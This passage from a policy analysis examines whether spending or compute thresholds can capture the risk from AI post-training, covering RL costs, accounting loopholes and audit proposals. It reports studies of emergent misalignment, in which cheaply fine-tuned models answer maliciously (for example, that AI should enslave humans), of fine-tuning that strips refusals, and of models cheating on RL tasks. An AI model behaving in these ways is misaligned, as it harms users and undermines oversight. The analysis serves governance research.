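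R1-Zero's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Some of that gain is reliability rather than new ability, given what Yue and colleagues found about base models that get many attempts. Even so, it is the clearest example among these cases of a gain that a spending trigger would miss, because the training came to only a fiftieth of SB 1047's $10 million threshold and a quarter of the 15% rule's threshold.

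DeepSeek's and Xiaomi's gains are hardly comparable, although DeepSeek appears to have got far more for its money. R1-Zero answered self-contained mathematics problems and started from a base model with little training in reasoning. MiMo worked through long software tasks after Xiaomi had already trained it on examples of agents doing similar work.

### One project, four RL shares

Morrison and colleagues measured the whole of Olmo 3's development, including experiments and failed runs, and found that RL took 17% of 8.34 million GPU-hours. Most of that RL was experimental, and in the final runs alone its share was about 8%. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, RL used 9% as many GPU-hours as pre-training, but only 0.4% as many FLOP by the token method. These percentages exclude another 4.9 million GPU-hours used to generate data on a supercomputer with different chips.

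The final RL runs used only a twelfth of all the GPU-hours used for RL. If the same proportion held for Xiaomi, its RL compute would have cost about $43 million in total, far above $10 million, rather than the $3.5 million for its two runs. That is a guess based on one much smaller project, and Xiaomi may have needed far fewer trials. But it shows that whether a law counts only final runs or all development can matter more than where the legislature sets the threshold.

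Post-training the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3 took 17 times as much energy as post-training the instruction-following version built on the same base, and generating attempted answers during RL accounted for 87% of the energy. RL added 8 to 13 points over the previous stage on tests of instruction-following and 5 to 6 on tests of complex reasoning. Gains for both sizes of model were within these ranges, although RL for the larger reasoning model took about ten times as many GPU-hours as RL for the smaller one.

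### Why GPT-5 took less compute than its predecessor

OpenAI has published no comparable figures, but outside estimates suggest that GPT-5 used less total training compute than GPT-4.5 despite being more capable. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models until recently used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. From around September 2024, the new methods behind reasoning models made extra post-training far more useful. Tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, and required much less additional compute because the starting amount was so small.

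In a rough hypothetical from Epoch AI, GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With the new methods, the same $2 million of post-training could bring a model with only $20 million of pre-training to the same level. A trigger based on post-training dollars would treat the two models the same, and the second model's total training spending would be almost 90% lower. Only the ratio of post-training to pre-training spending would move in the right direction, from 1% to 10%.

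OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the compute for experiments and enough good training tasks, and faced pressure from competitors to release something soon. OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model. All of this concerns only the final training run. Developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

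Epoch AI did not expect the pattern to last. By one estimate, compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that began at 1% of pre-training compute would match it after eight months, and further growth would take as much compute as growth in the whole budget. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, unless data or training tasks ran short.

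The disclosed cases suggest that RL's share is growing, though at a slower pace. RL used 3.75% as much chip time as pre-training for R1-Zero, 9% for Olmo 3's larger reasoning model and perhaps 12% for MiMo-V2.6-Pro. The three developers used different methods, and the last figure depends on an assumed price and chip speed. Still, a rough 12% is well above the 1% that Heim and Koessler took as typical when they advised regulators to leave post-training out.

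### The cases side by side

The table covers only RL, except in the rows for Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-5. Shares are relative to pre-training compute. Where two shares appear, the first is based on tokens and the second on chip time.

| Case | Cost | Share of pre-training compute | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | $2.6 million | 0.4–0.5% or about 12% | DeepSWE: 58.4 to 72.6 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | $0.9 million | 0.2–0.3% or about 8% | DeepSWE: 48.7 to 65.7 |
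| Qwen3.5-9B fine-tuned on MiMo's data | About $6,000 (estimate; excludes making the data) | Not published | SWE-bench Pro: 32.0 to 44.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | $202,000 | 3.75% (chip time) | AIME 2024: 15.6 to 77.9 |
| Olmo 3 32B reasoning model | About $190,000 (at $2 per GPU-hour) | 0.4% or 9% | 5 to 13 points, depending on the test |
| GPT-5 (Epoch AI's illustration) | $2 million | 10% | Equal to a model with ten times the pre-training |

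The gains in the table can't be compared directly, because they were measured on different tests and from different starting scores. R1-Zero started at 15.6%, with a lot of room to improve, while Pro started at 58.4. So although the most expensive run brought one of the smaller gains and one of the cheapest brought the largest, this doesn't show that spending is useless as a marker.

The cases are also too few, and they are not a fair sample. Only Xiaomi and DeepSeek published what a commercial model's RL cost. Companies mostly describe runs that worked and choose which tests to report, so expensive RL that achieved little is unlikely to appear. Xiaomi's trial with the unfrozen router is a rare exception, but Xiaomi did not publish its cost.

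The costs also measure different things. DeepSeek multiplied GPU-hours by an assumed rental price, and Xiaomi included the cost of a grading model, which took an eighth of the budget. The Olmo figure was converted from measured chip time, and the GPT-5 figure is an example rather than an estimate of what OpenAI spent. Every row leaves out most of the experiments that led to the final run.

Xiaomi's report plots DeepSWE scores against cumulative RL cost within each model's run. Both models' scores rise fairly steadily, with some dips between checkpoints, so for one developer using one recipe, more spending did go with more skill. But Flash gained more from $0.9 million of RL than Pro did from $2.6 million, so a dollar figure based on one model's curve would have misjudged the other model, even within the same company.

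## Whether spending predicts risk as well as skill

Regulators care about a model's skill mainly because of the harm the model could do. Post-training can increase that harm by adding a dangerous skill, changing how the model behaves, or weakening its safeguards against misuse. Spending millions of dollars may increase dangerous skill only modestly, while changing a model's behaviour can cost $10.

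### Adding a dangerous skill

In 2025, OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss-120b as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter. To estimate the worst an attacker could do with it, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an expert attacker who had a seven-figure dollar budget for chip time but could not have trained a comparable model from scratch. They compared the fine-tuned model with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a stronger OpenAI model whose weights are not public.

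In biology, the fine-tuning raised scores substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing questions. The fine-tuned model still beat o3 on only one of four internal tests, by one point, and human experts remained better at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On four tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, the model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model.

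In hacking, the training hardly helped. Scores on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored at or below o3's level. No model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues point out that the original model already had extensive training as an agent and never refused the hacking tasks, so there was less left to gain. Xiaomi's scores rose considerably between model generations, so the result doesn't reflect a general limit on hacking skill. It suggests that the effect of post-training spending depends on how much room for improvement earlier training has left.

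According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" capability in either area. In biology, "High" means giving a novice meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. METR (2025), an outside evaluation group, reviewed the methods under a non-disclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published its criteria for "High". OpenAI replied that it had internal thresholds but did not share them.

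The review also excluded actors with more resources than the assumed attacker, such as METR's example of a biology start-up that does major retraining and then releases the weights. The assumed attacker's budget was below even SB 1047's $10 million fine-tuning test, so a spending trigger would be most useful for actors like the start-up. The study therefore can't show whether a much larger budget would have produced a dangerous skill. Wallace and colleagues also caution that they may have underestimated the worst case, since their training sets were small and their scaffolding simple.

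In 2026, Thinking Machines, an American AI company, ran a similar but narrower exercise. It released an open-weight model called Inkling in July and tested versions of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small that it had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that these versions gave no new help with hacking or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and remained comparable to existing open models. But compliance training mostly reveals skills a model already has, so the result is weak evidence of what an attacker could add. Inkling was also well behind the leading closed models, scoring 54.3% on the SWE-Bench Pro coding test against 80.0% for Claude Fable 5, according to Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026).

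Both companies gave a lot of weight to whether their release added to the risk from models already available to download. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could each pass this check and still reach a dangerous level together. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls worst-case fine-tuning tests a necessary step before an open-weight release. However, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says it is unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously, so a developer that runs such a test can't yet be sure how much the test missed.

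### Changing how a model behaves

Far less spending can change a model's behaviour. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues at the non-profit Truthful AI fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), it did so 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while ordinary GPT-4o almost never did. Betley's team called the effect emergent misalignment. Another group later used bad medical and financial advice for training and got malicious answers 40% of the time.

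Al-Sibai, in *For $10, You Can Crack ChatGPT Into a Horrifying Monster*, reports that researchers at the firm AE Studio got similar behaviour from GPT-4o for a $10 charge on OpenAI's developer platform. The compute is just as small. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, use an outside estimate of 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o. If each example were 500 tokens long, one pass through all 6,000 would take:

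6 × 200 billion × 3 million ≈ 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP

That is about an eight-millionth of SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold.

Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem, because harmless training can cost as much as training that makes a model misaligned. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, from health to car maintenance. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect answers made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning it on correct answers to the same questions did not. They also caused misalignment with reinforcement learning, by rewarding incorrect answers. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause misalignment. For 12 of these datasets, they also trained each model on good answers to the same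 prompts, using identical settings, and its behaviour hardly changed.

Later work found the effect less general than it first appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it consistently, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Three others showed it in one of two runs. Larger models were generally more susceptible, and *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that alignment fell in all four large models it tested. Domingues and colleagues saw no clear link with size, and their most affected model had 14 billion parameters. But their largest had only 70 billion, so they didn't test the range where Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect most reliable.

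The two newest models in the Domingues study changed least. That may be a sign of progress, although the fine-tuning method may have reached too little of one model's network to have much effect. The most affected model lost almost seven points on general ability tests, so some of its apparent misalignment may have been a loss of ability.

The data matter too. Wang and colleagues found that ordinary human-written data caused broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model became slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Most of these experiments also measured models' answers to short questions rather than severe harm. Still, they show that a developer can change a model's behavior across many subjects at negligible expense.

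Even within one short run, most of the spending may be harmless. Schreiber and Goldstein trained each model for about 40 steps and checked it along the way. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 without significant misalignment, but it was badly misaligned by the end, after only about 4,000 more examples. Across the runs that became misaligned, stopping before that happened preserved an average of 93% of what the model had learned.

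Repairing a misaligned model can appear to require just as little spending. Wang and colleagues used 200 harmless examples to eliminate the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, as measured by their test questions. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, also saw a 14-billion-parameter model recover rapidly, but this effect largely disappeared once they made the good and bad answers similar in length. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a GPT-4o model that gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test after 10,000 corrective examples. It still gave misaligned answers to two of the eight questions when the prompts resembled its original coding data. More spending on repair therefore doesn't guarantee that the misalignment is gone, even if the model passes the usual test.

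### Weakening safeguards and paying for them

People can often weaken a model's safeguards at low cost once its weights are public, according to both the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) report that restoring an ability they had withheld during pre-training cost about $80 of chip time for their largest models and less for smaller ones. SB 1047's $10 million threshold is 125,000 times as high. These were specialised biology models, much smaller than leading language models, so the cost would probably be higher for the latter.

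Spending on safety training causes the opposite error. Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests with the same methods they use to teach it to code, and a rule that counts only total spending would treat both as signs of danger. Reflection AI, an American developer, included reinforcement learning for safety in the post-training of Beam, its first open-weight model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests. Under a spending trigger, the money spent on that safety training would have counted toward the threshold for regulating Beam.

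How much this matters depends on what happens when a developer crosses the spending threshold. If the only consequence is a new safety test, the burden is small and the test is worthwhile, because a model can still misbehave after training seems to have fixed the problem. If crossing the threshold brings costly duties or legal responsibility, a developer just below it has a reason to cut safety training. Legislators could exempt safety work from the count, but developers would then have a reason to label other work as safety work.

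### A strong base or a large bill

Supporters of spending triggers can reply that high total spending still identifies the companies able to build the most capable systems. OpenAI's study gives this some support, because Wallace and colleagues thought it realistic that an attacker with millions of dollars and expert staff could modify gpt-oss but not create it. If so, most people who want a dangerous model will depend on one that a richer developer has already made, and it makes sense for regulators to concentrate on those developers.

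That is an argument for counting a model's total cost, most of which usually comes from pre-training. It is a much weaker argument for treating further spending as a warning in itself. In hacking, o3's stronger starting point mattered more than the extra work on gpt-oss. Even after fine-tuning designed to make it more dangerous, gpt-oss did no better than o3, which had received no such training for the comparison.

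Beam shows that expensive post-training doesn't necessarily produce an especially dangerous model. Reflection AI used 10,500 chips for four weeks of RL. If all of them ran throughout, that is about 7.1 million GPU-hours, or $14 million at $2 per GPU-hour, more than five times Xiaomi's bill for its larger model. Reflection AI nevertheless rated Beam's effect as "Limited" in all four categories of severe risk that it assessed: biological weapons, chemical weapons, hacking and loss of control, though this is a developer's judgement of its own product. Still, Beam's pre-training took only about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the standard formula, a third of the EU's threshold, so the very large RL budget was spent on a fairly modest base model.

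At the other extreme, an attacker may not need to spend anything on training. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, and it refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks it was given.

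A small change could matter even more in a stronger model. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser, and had written working attacks without human guidance. Ten dollars' worth of training that made such a model willing to help criminals would be more worrying than $14 million of RL on a model with little hacking ability. The risk also depends on who has the weights. A developer that keeps them private can monitor use and withdraw access, but it can do neither for downloaded copies.

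No study has yet compared light spending on a strong base model with heavy spending on a weak one using the same measure of harm, so there is no reliable way to tell how much extra spending offsets a weaker base. But the existing evidence favours a rule that becomes stricter as the base model becomes more capable. SB 1047 did this crudely, by counting fine-tuning only when the base was already a covered model. The EU's one-third rule does the reverse. It lets an outside firm use more compute to modify a larger model before the firm becomes a provider, even though the larger model probably needs less extra training to become dangerous.

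## How spending can be hidden, split or relabelled

A rule that becomes stricter as the base model improves would still need a figure for post-training spending, which the developer would usually supply. Two honest developers can report very different figures for the same work because they disagree about whether to count failed runs, borrowed models and bought data. A developer that wants to stay under a limit can use any of these choices to report a lower figure.

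### Two sets of accounting rules

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, set out its preferred method for measuring training compute in an *Issue Brief*. The method would count almost only the operations that shape the finished model. Developers would leave out recomputation (calculating some intermediate results twice to save memory) and the training of branches they later discard. They would also report separately trained models separately, even if the models work together in one product.

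The Forum's other four recommendations cover measurement and reporting. A developer should count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. It may ignore details that together change the total by less than 5%, and it needs to report only its best variant of each base model in a given period, such as six months. It may calculate the total either by adding up operations with a formula or by multiplying chip time by the chips' peak speed.

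Casper and colleagues argue that several of these recommendations would let developers leave out large parts of the work. They propose seven principles instead:

1. Count all the cost and compute that went into developing the model.
2. Leave out what other people spent on open resources that already existed, such as public datasets and downloadable models.
3. Leave out work that reduces risk, so that the rule does not discourage it.
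4. Accept reasonable estimates.
5. Require itemised reports.
6. Set independent thresholds for cost and compute.
7. Update the thresholds and standards regularly.

| Disputed item | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Discarded runs | Leave out | Count |
| Teacher models used for distillation | Not mentioned; probably left out as separate models | Count, unless already openly available |
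| Bought data | Not mentioned; the price is irrelevant to a compute total | Count the price |
| Free open models | Not mentioned; probably counted if the developer trains them further | Leave out what others spent |
| Safety work | Count if it is part of training the model | Leave out |

The Forum would exclude discarded branches because their information is "not explicitly included in the final model". But under this rule, a developer that tries five RL runs of equal size and releases the best one would report only a fifth of the compute, even though it used the other four runs to make that choice. The European Commission, by contrast, counts discarded data. If a developer generates 100 sample answers and trains on only ten, the Commission counts all 100.

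Counting everything is also difficult because the same research can benefit many models. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute went into developing 36 pre-training techniques used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A regulator that wanted to include such work would need a rule for dividing its cost among the models that use it.

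The Forum has the better argument for leaving out recomputation. Recalculating every intermediate result adds about two operations per parameter and token to the usual six, but the model learns nothing more from them. It is harder to defend letting developers choose how to estimate compute. The Forum considers the formula more precise and often preferable, but also accepts estimates based on chip time. For Xiaomi's larger model, the formula gives about 3 × 10^22 FLOP of RL, while multiplying chip time by peak speed gives about 4.7 × 10^24, roughly 150 times as much.

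Developers could also use the 5% allowance to leave out an entire stage of training. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the allowance is 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is more than the highest estimate of the compute Xiaomi used for RL. The Forum's examples are minor parts of the network, so it probably did not intend the allowance to cover post-training, but its wording does not rule this out.

Casper and colleagues are sometimes more lenient. If a firm fine-tunes a downloadable model that took 10^26 FLOP to train, their second principle excludes that compute from the firm's total. This spares small firms from answering for compute they didn't use and may be unable to measure. However, the exemption suits a rule about responsibility better than one about danger, because the danger of a fine-tuned model depends heavily on its base model.

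### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

The widely quoted cost of less than $6 million for DeepSeek's V3 model depends heavily on the accounting. DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report gives the GPU time for each training stage and assumes a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 | 95.6% |
| Training on longer documents | 119,000 | $238,000 | 4.3% |
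| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 | 0.2% |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 | |

Casper and colleagues treat DeepSeek's published cost figure as incomplete. DeepSeek says in its own report that the figure covers only the official training and excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. DeepSeek did not publish the cost of the excluded work.

The missing experiments could easily have cost more than the official run. According to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, which draws on evidence from the stock-market listings of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, the run that produces a named model is only the last step in a long process. In 2024, OpenAI's final runs used a tenth of its research compute. If the same ratio held for V3, its full development cost would have been about $56 million, but this is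 only a guess because OpenAI is a much larger company.

DeepSeek's figure of 5,000 GPU-hours for post-training V3 also leaves out the training of another model whose answers it used. The company fine-tuned V3 partly on answers from an internal version of its reasoning model R1, and 5,000 GPU-hours can hardly have covered training that model as well, since the RL run for R1-Zero alone took about 100,000.

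Under the Forum's rules, DeepSeek could probably report V3 much as it did, but under Casper and colleagues' rules it would have to add the teacher and the experiments. If the internal teacher's post-training cost about as much as the published R1's, or $294,000, including it would raise V3's total cost by only 5%. But it would raise the post-training cost about thirtyfold, from $10,000 to about $304,000. A disagreement over whether to include the teacher would therefore matter little for a threshold on the whole model's cost, but would make a separate post-training threshold unreliable.

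### Gaps that published figures already show

According to Epoch AI, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99% of training compute when European legislators drafted the AI Act, so disputes about the rest mattered little. They matter more now, and developers' own figures show how much the totals depend on what is included. None of these figures shows that a developer made its choices to avoid a law. DeepSeek faced no compute threshold when it published V3's costs.

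Mid-training is the easiest place to move post-training work. DeepSeek listed its training on longer documents separately from both pre-training and post-training. Counting that stage as post-training would have increased the post-training total almost 25-fold, from 5,000 to 124,000 GPU-hours. A developer could also add worked solutions and records of agents completing tasks to the end of pre-training, so that the later RL run needs less compute. This is also a normal way to prepare a model, as Xiaomi's mid-training of MiMo shows.

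Relabelling post-training as earlier training would have been useful to developers under SB 1047, which had a separate threshold for fine-tuning a covered model. Training finished before the model counted as covered went towards the much higher threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The state laws avoid this problem by using a running total that counts both stages equally. A legislature that wanted a separate post-training figure would need the itemised reports that Casper and colleagues recommend, with a description of the data used at each stage.

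Training on another model's outputs makes a larger difference to how much compute is counted. The state laws count the operations used to train a model but do not mention those used to train the "teacher" model whose outputs it learns from. Europe's guidelines count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, but that amount is usually small. If MiMo-V2.6-Pro had written all 77.4 billion tokens that Xiaomi used to fine-tune Qwen3.5-9B, generating them would have taken about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute used to pre-train MiMo-V2.6-Pro. The guidelines exempt publicly accessible data, which gives developers a reason to publish their synthetic data before training on it.

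Pistillo and Villalobos propose adjusting the threshold by up to a factor of ten to account for the compute that distillation saves. Casper and colleagues would count a private teacher model directly. Their exemption for open models, however, leaves a gap if a developer can publish a teacher's weights and then distil from it without counting it. Their second principle refers to "pre-existing" models, but this helps only if a regulator excludes models that the developer or its partners released for this purpose.

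Rules that count only computing operations, including the three state laws, leave out spending on human data, even when the data costs far more than the compute, as Zhu and Kang estimate it did for SkyRL-SQL. A dollar limit does not necessarily fix this, because SB 1047's limit covered only the cost of compute, not money paid to annotators.

Casper and colleagues propose an independent cost threshold that would include such payments. A developer could still mix human and machine-made data to stay just below both the cost and compute limits.

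Developers can also move effort to inference, which no existing threshold counts, although they have good commercial reasons to do so. Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting inference compute into training compute. Neither that conversion nor Ord's lower threshold deals well with outputs that a company saves for later training, because the same computation can first serve a customer and then produce training data.

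### Loopholes argued from the wording

The way legislators wrote the rules could also let firms stay below a threshold by splitting compute between them, although the case for this rests on hypothetical examples. Suppose one firm adds 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP to a base model trained with 5 × 10^25, and another firm then adds the same amount. Together they have added 60% of the original compute, but each has added only 30%, so neither reaches the one-third share that would make it a provider in the EU. Under SB 1047, two firms could similarly have each used 2 × 10^25 FLOP to fine-tune a covered model without either reaching the threshold of 3 × 10^25.

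Casper and colleagues define a developer so that several legal entities in a formal partnership can count as one. This would cover partners who split the work, but not two unconnected firms that modify the same downloadable model one after the other. A regulator would also have trouble proving an informal agreement.

A company could split post-training work across several releases, because New York and Illinois set no numerical threshold for a "substantially modified version". Ten updates that each add 5% of the original training compute would add 50% in total, but the developer might judge each one too small to report. Itemised reports would let a regulator add up the updates since the last test.

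The Forum's six-month rule would make this harder to notice. A developer that made one variant for coding and another for biology could report only the one it considered best overall. The Forum argues that testing every variant would be extremely expensive and reveal little more. That argument is reasonable for minor variants, but not for a weaker model that the developer has trained in one dangerous subject.

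Pistillo and Villalobos describe another method, model expansion, in which a developer trains a small model, enlarges its network and continues training. They estimate that this saves 20 to 76% of the compute. With a 76% saving, a model trained with 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP would match one that took 10^26 FLOP without expansion. The AI Act counts "cumulative" compute, which should include both stages, but the total could still fall below the Act's threshold.

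One proposed fix is to adjust the compute count for the saving. With savings of 20 to 76%, a regulator would have to multiply the total by between 1.25 and about 4.2, and developers would dispute the multiplier. Expansion may also simply be a sensible way to save money. A regulator that adjusted for every efficient technique would be estimating capability rather than counting compute.

Developers would gain from relabelling capability work as safety work only if the law exempted safety work, as Casper and colleagues recommend. Much post-training serves both purposes. When Xiaomi fixed RL tasks that let its models cheat, it discouraged dishonest behaviour and also made the training better at teaching the models to code. A developer could honestly describe that as either safety work or capability work, so the exemption would need to define safety work without relying on the developer's stated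 intent.

### Defining "capabilities activities"

Several researchers proposed such definitions in November 2026 for a different purpose, which was to slow, or "pace", AI development by limiting the compute that companies use to improve their models. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set three conditions for a definition. Restricting the activities it covers should substantially slow progress, the restriction should still work when companies adjust or rename their work to escape it, and experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given activity.

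They point out that counting all of an AI company's work would satisfy every condition. They propose exemptions anyway, because companies could then use their remaining compute for safety, and because access for outside users spreads both power and knowledge of what models can do. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress. If the definition proves too hard to apply, they suggest dropping the exemption for narrow safety work, the one for narrow product development, or both.

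AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes a blunter option that avoids most of these judgements. A government could enforce a temporary pause by requiring companies to use all their compute for inference.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, also lean towards over-counting. They would count compute as capabilities work if it improves capabilities at all, even when it also improves safety. That includes compute for experimenting on algorithms and data, generating and filtering data, training more capable models, and any internal use of models that supports this work. They admit that capabilities work is hard to define precisely and that there are many borderline cases.

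The proposed system would start with a log of every job on a company's chips. Each entry would include the GPU-hours, chip type, time and person responsible. Entries for research jobs would also include the code and datasets, while those for inference would include the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training. The company would then use AI and human reviewers to classify the jobs, and might publish the totals every two weeks.

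The published report would divide compute among these categories:

- serving customers, with a separate figure for output that the company later uses in training;
- safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse;
- capabilities research and development;
- research and development with little effect on capabilities;
- idle chips.

In their illustration, capabilities research takes 64% of compute and customer output that feeds into training takes another 2%, for a capabilities total of 66%. Counting that 2% closes one of the gaps in training-compute rules. Otherwise, a company could save its customers' conversations, paraphrase them and train on the result without counting the compute that produced the conversations.

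An outside auditor would check the report, which would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classified as non-capabilities work, with projects that used more compute more likely to be chosen. If 10% of the compute in that category really went to capabilities work, reviewers who recognised every mislabelled project they saw would have a 96% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9^30). At 2%, the chance falls to about 45%. Sampling should therefore catch large-scale relabelling but could easily miss an occasional disguised project.

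Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method could withstand companies determined to evade it. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even under significant pressure. The figure is an estimate for a system nobody has built yet. Larsen and Dean (2026) wrote on the AI Futures Project's blog that they were not very confident in any particular detail of the proposal.

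The same post considers a 15% cap on capabilities compute. If the 6% error is a share of a company's total compute, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%, or 1.4 times its limit.

Companies have started to publish some of this information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access similar to what its internal risk teams have, so that they can monitor such figures themselves.

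### Auditing a post-training budget

Logs like these would help with post-training, mainly because they record GPU-hours. Estimates of Xiaomi's RL compute differed widely because nobody outside the company knew how fast the chips ran. Counting GPU-hours doesn't require knowing that speed, and the count includes the time chips spend waiting for a model to finish its attempts.

An auditor would still have to piece together each post-training run from different parts of the log. Dean and Larsen classify the attempts that a model makes during RL as internal inference, while the updates to its weights would presumably appear as research and development. For Xiaomi's larger model, generating the attempts and updating the weights each took about 44% of the cost, so a regulator that looked under only one heading would miss more than half of it. The proposed log links jobs to the processes that started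 them, which should let the auditor match the attempts to the updates.

Assigning the compute to a particular model could be harder. The log format requires a model name for inference but not for research jobs, which it identifies by their owner, code and datasets. This is enough for a company-wide cap, but to work out how much post-training a model had received since its last safety test, an auditor would need a model identifier for every training job and a rule for assigning compute from experiments that benefited several models.

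Checking one model's spending also requires much more precision than checking a company's. An error of 6% of OpenAI's 2024 research compute would be $300 million, more than half the cost of its final training runs and 30 times SB 1047's $10 million threshold for fine-tuning. An audit could verify a company's overall allocation quite well and still be unable to show whether one model had crossed a limit that small.

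The cheapest changes would barely show up in compute logs. Westover and Sheffield treat activities that need little compute as negligible, which makes sense for a limit on the overall pace of research. But $10 of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour, and human experts can write valuable training data without using a company's chips. A post-training audit would therefore need invoices and data records as well as GPU-hours, and even these would be little help in judging how dangerous a very cheap modification is.

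Some compute might never be logged. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) says the basic way round almost any restriction on AI research is to use chips that nobody effectively monitors. Dean and Larsen consider outside compute and misclassified capabilities work among the most worrying routes, because companies could drift into either without deliberately lying. They recommend that companies explicitly state that they are doing neither, and that these statements eventually carry legal liability. Post-training is particularly easy to move to outside chips because a single run can be as small as Xiaomi's.

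Physical measurements could provide a check that doesn't rely on the company's records. In a test reported in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), a monitor that read the electrical current supplied to a chip caught nearly all hidden training. However, it compared the signal with a reference recording, and the check could fail without warning if that recording was corrupt. The method also works only on chips the auditor knows about, and detecting a training run does not show whether the developer is teaching the model to refuse hacking requests or to carry them out.

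## How fixed thresholds have fared since 2025

Even a perfectly audited total is useful only if the threshold still separates the models that worry regulators from the rest. California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP took effect on 1 January 2026. By the end of the year, Anthropic had disclosed that most of its new models were below it. OpenAI models had also broken into another company's systems, and the law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. Anthropic's disclosure shows a weakness in compute thresholds, but the lack of a reporting requirement for the break-in is mostly due to how California defined an incident.

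### Leading models below 10^26

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), some of these models advanced the frontier, and some used considerably less compute than that figure. McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated Claude's training compute, and that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms.

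His figure includes post-training, according to a later clarification reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Leaving out RL therefore doesn't explain the low totals, and most of these models would also have fallen below the threshold under California's running total.

Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may be important exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that they may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP. If so, the threshold covered the models most likely to be dangerous but missed models trained with less compute that were also near the frontier. That would be a partial failure, and less serious than it sounds, because a company with even one model above the threshold is still a frontier developer under California's law.

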